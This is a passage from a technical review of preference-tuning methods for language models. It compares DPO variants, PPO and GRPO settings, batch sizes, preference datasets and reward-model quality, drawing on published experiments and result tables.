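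The evaluation set had 40,430 question pairs, so the gap of 0.14 points is about 57 answers, or roughly one standard error. But the sweep covered only a fourfold range of learning rates and a fivefold range of β, and it varied one setting at a time. The 4B grid of Mahadik and colleagues spans a twentyfold range of learning rates and includes many combinations of the two settings.

The task also left little for DPO to change. Feng and Yang write their loss without a reference policy:

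L = −log σ(β · [log P(a) − log P(b)])

With only two possible labels, P(b) is 1 − P(a), and at β = 1 this expression reduces to −log P(a), the ordinary supervised loss. DPO was therefore continuing nearly the same training that the model had already had for nine epochs. At the chosen settings, DPO raised an SFT checkpoint's accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05%, a gain of 0.18 points. The effect of the learning rate, though small in absolute terms, is more than three quarters of that gain. At 4B in the larger study, the spread was 1.7 times the gain. With one run per setting and differences this small, the GPT-2 sweep gives little evidence about how sensitive DPO is to its settings when it can improve a model more.

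Scores were also close together on a second easy task. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using eight different losses. With seven of them, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries in 90% to 93% of comparisons, and with the eighth they did so in 87%. When nearly every tuned run succeeds, neither the settings nor the loss can make much difference.

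### Eight losses with comparable tuning

The summarisation runs belong to a larger comparison of DPO with seven alternatives. Gorbatovski and colleagues sort the losses by how they treat the two answers in a pair. If s(a) and s(b) are the scores that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, a pairwise loss depends only on their difference, as in

−log σ(β · [s(a) − s(b)])

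DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. A pointwise loss instead pushes one score up and the other down separately, as in

−log σ(β · s(a)) − log σ(−β · s(b))

ASFT takes this form, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO follow the same idea. The losses also differ in how they score an answer. DPO compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference policy, whereas ORPO and ASFT use the log of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability adjusted for length.

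ORPO and ASFT originally had no β and combined supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the stages. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4% in the same experiment, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. ORPO's 14.8% was already the best result from a search over learning rates, loss weights and one or two epochs, so separating the stages helped it more than adjusting the existing settings had.

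They then added a β to both losses and tuned it. The baseline was β = 1, which reproduces the original preference loss, at its best learning rate. In the main 8B experiment, which used more data for supervised fine-tuning, tuning β added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On the summarisation task, it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

The ORPO result shows that the ranking of losses can depend on whether β is tuned. ORPO's best run at 8B scored 28.3%, so it must have scored about 24.8% with β = 1. Tuned DPO scored 26.8%, which would put it two points ahead of ORPO if ORPO's β were left at 1, but 1.5 points behind when both are tuned.

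For the full comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss and up to four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. The ranges for β differ because the same value has different effects in different losses. For the 8B model, the stated ranges allow 18 combinations for DPO, 36 for NCA and only 7 for SimPO, which had a single learning rate. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B after training on UltraFeedback.

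| Loss | Type | Best run (%) | Mean of the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 20.3 |

The pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight losses, this one gives the largest advantage over the remaining four, so a permutation test gives p = 1/70, or 0.014. The same split also gave the largest advantage on three other chat measures at 8B. Unequal tuning budgets do not explain the gap, since NCA had the most combinations of settings and still scored well below SimPO, which had the fewest.

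Averaging each loss's top three runs shows whether its rank depends on one lucky configuration. The pairwise losses still all score above the pointwise ones, with a lowest pairwise mean of 25.7% and a highest pointwise mean of 22.8%. Within the pairwise group, however, ORPO drops from first place to last, because its second and third best runs averaged only 24.4%. DPO's next two runs averaged 25.8%, one point below its best. Someone with a small tuning budget might therefore do better with DPO than with ORPO, even though ORPO's best run scored higher.

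The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses also depended on the model and the task. It appeared with Mistral 7B, but shrank to 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with a 3B Llama model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers without a judge. At 7B, the results for the two types of loss overlapped. At 14B, the four pairwise losses averaged 31.5% to 32.8% accuracy over six benchmarks, and the four pointwise losses averaged 30.8% to 31.0%.

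Their explanation is that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt, which does not help separate good answers from bad ones. Pairwise training avoids this because adding the same constant to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, whereas it usually changes a pointwise loss. In a simulation with very small neural networks, the pairwise losses had a clear advantage only at intermediate sizes. The smallest networks could not learn the harder pairs under either type of loss, and the largest had more than enough capacity to learn both the average scores and the differences between answers. That matches the pattern in the language models, though calling a task "intermediate" after seeing the results makes the explanation hard to refute.

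Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters less than the choice between a pairwise and a pointwise loss. This holds among the popular losses, which other researchers had already selected for working well, but the paper's extra experiments show that a poor score can do more harm than a pointwise loss. Replacing DPO's score with one based on a different divergence, the forward KL, reduced accuracy at 14B from 32.8% to 28.4%. Switching that version from pairwise to pointwise lowered accuracy by only another 0.9 points.

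### Claimed improvements over DPO

These experiments also show roughly how much someone who has already tuned DPO could gain by switching to another loss. At 8B, the best of the other seven losses beat DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where each score had a standard error of about 0.8. On Arena-Hard, the largest gain over DPO was 2.5 points, from SimPO. None of the seven beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the 3B model, or in mathematics at either size. The gains that did appear are somewhat overstated, because picking the best of seven noisy scores favours lucky ones.

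Tuning β alone changed ORPO's score by 3.5 points, so a new loss that beats DPO by two or three points may do so only because the DPO baseline was poorly tuned. A convincing comparison would start both losses from the same SFT checkpoint and give each a similar number of runs, with the learning rate and β tuned together. It would also report several of the best runs for each loss. The evidence here covers fixed sets of preference pairs and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Losses may differ more when the model keeps generating new answers during training.

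The same standard applies to losses that adjust β automatically. β-DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes β during training according to the quality and difficulty of the data. This could save developers from searching for one good value. But as Kruzhilov shows, β still multiplies the gradient. AdamW cancels a constant factor, but its running averages cover many batches, so a batch with a high β still gets a larger share of the update. An improvement could therefore come from reweighting the data or changing the effective step size, even if the pull towards the reference policy is no better. Separating these effects requires a baseline with a fixed β and a learning rate tuned for it.

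Automatic adjustment can also add new settings. α-DPO, a related method, keeps β fixed and adapts the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Its loss has three constants, β, α and γ, while DPO's has only β. If its developers search over all three but try only a few values of β for DPO, α-DPO has more chances to produce a high score.

Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) automated the design of the loss itself. They asked a language model to write new loss functions as code, trained models with them and gave it the scores so that it could propose better ones. One of the resulting losses, DiscoPOP, blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one, in proportions that depend on β · Δ. Such a search can find losses that no sweep over β includes, so its possible gains are not limited to those available from tuning DPO's settings.

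However, choosing the highest-scoring of many losses tends to overstate its advantage. Suppose a language model proposes 100 losses that are as good as DPO, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On average, the best of 100 scores would be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear to beat DPO by about 2 points. To rule out a false gain of this kind, the researchers would have to retrain with the winning loss, score it on new prompts, and compare it with the best DPO configuration from a search of similar size.

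## KL coefficient, batch size and implementation choices in PPO

PPO involves more choices that a developer can get wrong than DPO does. Its results depend on the learning rate and the KL coefficient, and also on how the training program estimates advantages, how many answers it collects between updates and how often it reuses them. Bad choices can leave the model worse than the SFT checkpoint. Newer methods avoid some of these problems but have sensitive settings of their own.

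### How PPO runs go wrong

PPO's updates depend on each token's advantage, the difference between the reward that followed and the value model's prediction. Each estimate is noisy because one answer is a small sample of what could have followed. Averaging over more answers reduces this noise, by a factor of about 2.8 if the batch grows from 64 to 512 and the answers are independent. Many programs also normalise the advantages, subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't change the size of the updates.

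Splitting a large batch of answers across several updates can also make PPO unstable. Ivison and colleagues tried to speed up training by collecting answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, while still updating the model on 64 at a time. By the last of the eight updates, the model differed from the version that had generated the answers. Their code, like most PPO implementations, also calculated token probabilities and value predictions only once for the whole batch. Training became severely unstable because the value model did not learn fast enough to supply reliable advantages. They addressed this by recalculating both quantities before each update, using the current models.

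Reusing answers carries a similar risk. In the same project, more than one pass over each round of answers destabilised training. More than one epoch over the prompts did not improve the model and occasionally made it collapse. Yet Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained for five epochs on dialogue and 16 on programming, keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score. Keeping the best checkpoint protects against a late collapse, but which checkpoint is best depends on the benchmark. When Ivison and colleagues extended their best run to three epochs, the IFEval score peaked after half an epoch and the GSM8K score after one, while the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising.

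Other implementation choices are written into the code and rarely appear in a sweep. Ivison and colleagues compared their PPO implementation with four others. Only theirs and AlpacaFarm's initialize the value model from the reward model, and only theirs gives a large negative reward to answers that hit the length limit.

### Why programming was more sensitive than dialogue

Xu and colleagues started from basic PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn: advantage normalisation, a larger batch, and a reference policy that slowly follows the model being trained. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for APPS, a benchmark of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The APPS columns show the share of problems for which at least one of five programs passed every test.

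| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On dialogue, the three changes together added 0.012, about 6% of PPO's total gain over the SFT checkpoint. On introductory programming problems they added 26.4 points, but 20.6 of those only made up for what basic PPO had lost relative to the SFT checkpoint, so the final version ended 5.8 points above that checkpoint.

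Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, but normalisation added more at all three APPS levels. The order in which they added the two changes may matter, because both make the updates steadier, so whichever came first would probably have shown the larger gain.

The type of reward helps explain the difference between the tasks. A program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. If a model solves problems 1% of the time, 53% of batches of 64 contain no correct program, compared with 0.6% of batches of 512. A batch with no correct program gives the model no example of what to do more often. A dialogue reward model, by contrast, gives different scores to almost any two answers, so even a small batch contains better and worse examples. The programming runs also used a larger model, longer answers and more epochs, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

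### Choosing the KL coefficient

Xu and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient, this time using a 13B model for programming and averaging over the APPS problems.

| KL coefficient | Dialogue reward | APPS average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | 13.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 14.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 15.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 14.9% |

Dialogue was more sensitive to the KL coefficient than code generation. Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 removed nearly half of dialogue's gain over the SFT checkpoint but lowered the APPS score by only 0.2 points. On APPS, having no penalty gave the worst result. The size of the reward probably explains part of this difference. At a coefficient of 0.2, the log probability ratios would have to sum to 50 before the penalty cancelled the reward of 10 for a correct program. Typical reward-model scores differ by less than 10, so the same coefficient has a larger effect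 relative to the reward. The best coefficient also depends on the benchmark. As Ivison and colleagues lowered it, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose but accuracy on GSM8K fell.

A sweep over fixed coefficients leaves out the option of moving the reference policy. With a fixed reference, the penalty limits how far the model can travel in total. With a moving one, it mainly limits how fast the model can change. Suppose training reaches the ideal solution for reward r and coefficient λ, then starts again with that solution as the new reference:

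π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/λ), and π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/λ) = π_ref · exp(2r/λ)

The second round therefore has the same ideal solution as a single run with half the coefficient. After i rounds, the equivalent coefficient is λ/i. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lowering the coefficient to λ/i in round i worked better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference worked better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round. The theory does not predict the difference because it describes the ideal solution, and real runs stop short of it.

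Even the best run in a large sweep can fall well short of what the objective allows. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the highest average reward a model can reach for a given KL divergence from its starting point. If π\* is the ideal solution, its gain in reward is

λ · [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*)]

They estimated this limit by scoring answers from the starting model, without any training. They then swept the settings of PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO without a value model) on summarisation and safety tasks. The best runs of all three stayed substantially below the limit. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it, but needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt at the high end. Better training methods could therefore improve the score more than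 tuning the settings of existing ones. However, the limit applies to the reward model's score, and a higher score does not guarantee a better answer.

### Trading quality for time

Generating answers took more than 95% of the training time in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs. A GPU or similar chip can generate many answers at once with little extra delay, so collecting more per round saves time. They measured how this affected a 13B model's average score across their benchmark categories, with the same number of updates in every run.

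| Prompts per round | Answers per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

In this rare direct measurement of the trade-off between training time and quality, training became five times as fast and the score fell by 0.6 points. The SFT checkpoint scored 56.8, so the fastest run kept 88% of the original gain. The true loss could be smaller or larger, because the paper's main results give 62.2 for the same 60-hour setup, which differs by 0.5 points from the score in this comparison. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data after about nine hours of training, so PPO lost most of its advantage over DPO in the fastest run.

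A search could use the fast version to compare configurations and the slow one to train the final model. Training five candidates in the slow version, at 60 hours each, would take 300 hours. Training all five in the fast version and then retraining the best one in the slow version would take 120. This works only if the same configuration is best in both versions, which the experiment did not test.

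Larger batches can save time without stale samples if the program uses each batch for a single update. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a rule for when they do in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* A run that needs N answers to reach a target score and processes q answers per hour takes N/q hours, so a larger batch saves time only if it raises q by a larger factor than it raises N.

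They tested the rule on mathematics problems with GRPO and a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. With this adjustment, the model learned about equally well from the same number of answers at batch sizes of 64 to 1,024 prompts, but not at 2,048 and above. With the best of the larger batch sizes, training reached the target in 29% less time.

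Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate increased the number of answers the model needed by 67% and made the run longer overall. A sweep that varied only batch size would have wrongly favoured the smaller batch. Within the range where the square-root rule holds, a search can treat batch size and learning rate almost as a single setting.

The 29% saving is much smaller than the fivefold speedup in the earlier PPO experiment. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues started from a system that already overlapped generation with training, so it had less idle time to remove.

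### GRPO and REINFORCE-style methods

REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than PPO, raises or lowers the probability of a whole answer in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

(rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Group-based methods have no value model that can lag behind, and they include normalisation by design. But if every answer in a group receives the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Most recent sweeps of these methods use mathematics or programming tasks with checkable answers, so their numbers may not apply to preference tuning.

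Clipping is one of the most sensitive settings. GRPO usually keeps PPO's limit of 20% in both directions, while DAPO, a popular variant, typically raises the upper limit to 28%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the upper limit affected DAPO's final performance as well as its speed. Performance rose with the limit up to a point and then fell.

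CISPO, a REINFORCE-style loss that caps the weight of each token, was much less sensitive to its clipping limit. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave no significant differences. A developer using CISPO therefore has less to gain from searching over the limit, because most reasonable values work. GSPO clips the probability ratio of the whole answer and needs far smaller limits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends about 0.0003 and warns that GRPO's value of 0.2 makes the calculation fail immediately. Khatri and colleagues got their best results at 0.004 to 0.005, more than ten times the guide's value. Small changes hardly mattered once the order of magnitude was right, though some GSPO runs still diverged midway.

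The learning-rate schedule can also determine whether a run collapses. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), GRPO with a batch size of 64 collapsed immediately under a constant learning rate, with every training method tested. Warming up the rate and then gradually decreasing it prevented this. Khatri and colleagues, however, used a constant rate after warm-up in runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours, with batches of at least 512 answers. A schedule that works at one batch size may therefore fail at another.

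Many of these runs have no KL penalty, since a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. But the penalty can still be necessary for stability. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same GRPO program for all tasks and needed no penalty for two programming tasks. For story generation it used a coefficient of 0.001, because Llama models did not train stably without the penalty.

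### Reaching a higher level or reaching it sooner

A short run cannot show whether a change raises the final performance or only speeds up training. To separate the two, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The rewards in this study come from checking answers (+1 for correct, −1 for wrong), not from preferences. A curve that only rises may not suit preference tuning, where the answers can get worse while the reward model's score still improves.

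The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and produced a recipe called ScaleRL, based on CISPO. The model reaches 90% of its possible gain at C_mid · 9^(1/B) GPU-hours, the value shown in the last column below.

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling A | C_mid | B | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8B model, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 8,000 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 9,800 |
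| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 40,000 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 36,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 16,000 |

Repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, A, so the two smaller batch sizes have effectively the same ceiling. The batch of 2,048 has a higher ceiling but takes about five times as long to approach it as the standard version takes to approach its own. After 2,542 GPU-hours, the standard version has made half of its possible gain and the large-batch version only 8%. A search that stopped there would choose the smaller batch.

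The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but the run levelled off near 0.65. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most projects can use. It compares the curve above with a simpler one that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both fitted the observed data closely, and their predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in programming and planning. Early results can therefore support a modest extrapolation, but the ceiling remains uncertain.

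Khatri and colleagues started from a basic recipe similar to GRPO and found that replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO raised the performance ceiling, A. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The extra precision reduces small mismatches between the token probabilities in the generation and training programs. Larger batches, longer answers and a well-chosen clipping limit for DAPO also raised the ceiling.

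Other choices mainly affected speed, though some also raised the ceiling slightly. These included how the program averages the loss over tokens, how it normalises advantages, which prompts it repeats, and how it runs generation and training in parallel. Three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well, whereas normalisation gave a 20-point gain on APPS. But all three already subtracted the group mean, and the batch was twelve times as large as in the basic PPO runs.

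The effect of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. After combining the best choices into ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The ceilings all stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, and the reversals mostly affected speed. Even the higher precision, which had raised the basic recipe's ceiling by 0.09, made little difference to the 8B model, though it still helped the larger one.

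## Preference data and the choice of reward model

Before tuning, a developer has to choose the preference pairs and, for PPO, a reward model. The choice of pairs can change the result far more than switching between DPO and PPO. A more accurate reward model often improves the trained model only slightly, and getting its full benefit can require a different KL coefficient.

### Fourteen datasets from one starting model

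In 2024, Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, starting each run from the same 13B SFT checkpoint, Tülu 2. Two of the datasets are versions of UltraFeedback with different labels. The final score averages six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The comparison still shows how much the data can matter, although the model and datasets are now old. The table shows results for nine of the 14 datasets.

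| Preference data | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Human annotators | 9,686 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web forums | 500,000 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web forums | 500,000 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | Human annotators | 9,270 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
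| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 158,530 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | Language model | 180,099 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Language model | 60,908 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate scores | Language model | 60,908 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

The averages span 9.5 points. When Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five of these datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. Changing how UltraFeedback's labels were computed, from one overall score to an average of scores for separate qualities such as helpfulness, also made a difference of 0.7 points.

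Low safety scores account for the low end of the range. Chatbot Arena volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers, and the model trained on their 2024 votes lost 34 points on safety, while its average over the other five categories rose from 49.8 to 50.2. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the range shrinks to 4.8 points, which is still about seven times the difference between the algorithms.

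The comparison probably favours some datasets. Ivison and colleagues chose the learning rate and β in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used them for every dataset, although the best DPO settings can change with the data. Every run also made three passes over its dataset, so training on the largest datasets involved about 70 times as many updates as training on the smallest. Some of the small datasets may have scored poorly because training had barely changed the model.

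### Why more pairs did not mean better models

The 9,270 pairs in HelpSteer produced a better average than the 500,000 in SHP-2, but within a single dataset, more data did help. For the comparison with PPO, Ivison and colleagues cut three large datasets to the size of UltraFeedback and reran DPO on them.

| Dataset | Full size | Average, full dataset | Average, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
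| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Using eight times as many StackExchange pairs added 1.1 points, while replacing the smaller StackExchange set with the same number of UltraFeedback pairs added 4.3 points.

More pairs average out random mistakes in the labels, but they don't correct a consistent bias. If forum users tend to vote for jokes or early replies, a larger sample of votes only teaches the model that habit more precisely.

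Even unbiased labels bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the possible answers as having normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that a model trained on M comparisons, at a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, can gain no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about the rest. The model can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, so the bound has the same form as the one for n trials of random search, σ · √(2 ln n). With p = 1 and no limit from K, going from 60,908 comparisons to 500,000 raises the bound by only 9%.

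Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70B reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, used each to select among up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true reward reached. For the 0.6B reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, one in log M explained 99.0%, and one in √M explained only 80%. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but growth was clearly slow. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model against the rewards.

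### Preferred and rejected answers

Making the preferred answer better or the rejected one worse can improve a preference pair. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested each change separately. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a strong reward model, and ran DPO on an 8B model with different pairings of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The SFT checkpoint scored 12.7%.

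| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5 |
| Best | Third | 34.2 |
| Best | Second | 33.6 |
| Second | Worst | 30.9 |
| Third | Worst | 26.7 |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the preferred answer moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the rejected answer. Lowering the quality of the preferred answer also narrows the quality gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate these effects. Better answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points when they held the gap nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when they kept the preferred answers fixed.

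Their theory explains the asymmetry. For a given prompt, let w(y) be the probability that y is the preferred answer in a pair and l(y) the probability that it is the rejected one, and suppose the two are drawn independently. The odds that a is preferred to b, and not the other way round, are then w(a)l(b) / (w(b)l(a)). The DPO loss is lowest when β · Δ equals the logarithm of these odds, which gives

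π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (w(y) / l(y))^(1/β)

If an answer almost never appears as the preferred answer, its target probability is close to zero, and including it more often as the rejected answer changes little. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to w(y), so the ideal model only reproduces the preferred answers. At the much smaller values of β commonly used, the ideal model concentrates on the answers with the highest ratio and could produce better answers than the average preferred one. It still gets no direct signal to produce good answers that appear in no pair.

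Supervised training on the preferred answers scored nearly as well on AlpacaEval 2 as DPO trained on the best and worst answers (35.8% against 36.5%), as we would expect if DPO mostly teaches a model to imitate the preferred answers. But DPO scored higher on IFEval (77.4% against 74.1%) and on a test of truthfulness (62.2% against 57.1%), so the rejected answers were useful there.

Ivison and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about answer quality. They split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers and trained on 10,000 pairs from each group. The average scores were 57.3 with answers from strong models, 58.1 with middling ones and 57.5 with weak ones, which suggested that good labels matter more than good answers. But they grouped answers by model, and a weak model still writes some good answers. They also took the best answer available in each group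 as the preferred one. Pan and colleagues sorted individual answers by quality, which tests its effect more directly.

It is less certain how much the quality of the preferred answers matters, because a reward model chose those answers and a language model judged the results. The two models may share biases that people don't have. On GSM8K, which doesn't need a judge, improving the preferred answers while keeping the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers nearly constant added only 0.7 and 2.8 points.

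### Better reward models, similar trained models

For their PPO runs, Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of 13B and 70B parameters, each on UltraFeedback alone and on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They scored the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT checkpoint and to train a 13B model with PPO.

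| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The reward models' RewardBench scores differed by 18.8 points, but the average scores after PPO differed by only 1.2, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score led to the lowest average. Scores for individual abilities varied more than the averages did. GSM8K scores spanned 7 points and account for most of the small lead of the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

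Later work found the same disconnect with more reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder test, in which the reward model has to find the one correct answer among four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. When they used 17 reward models for PPO, very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to trained models that performed similarly, roughly level with those trained with DPO.

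Some high-scoring reward models did badly in PPO when they had been built from a different model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, and reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve it, even though both models descend from the same base model. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not solve the problem. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to build one from their own model, instead of downloading the finished one.

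Picking the best of 16 answers is easier for a reward model than guiding PPO, because it only has to score a good answer highest and the language model that writes the answers doesn't change. In PPO, the size of the score differences also matters, and as the language model changes during training, its answers become less like the text used to measure the reward model's accuracy.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

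Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed the effect of the score differences. Leaving out the KL penalty, reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction

average of (r(x, y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt, and the average runs over answers y from the current model. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 has perfect accuracy, but r − r̄ is always close to zero, so the model hardly learns. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers the model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

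Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise their variance, but developers commonly put reward models on the same scale. The variance still differs between reward models because one may use most of its range on answers that the model being tuned seldom writes.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a REINFORCE-style method, using a strong public reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on its preferences and also made a compressed copy of it that ranked every pair correctly. The copy had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models. Training with the copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the five trained models worked better than the true reward, which had a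 variance of 0.256.

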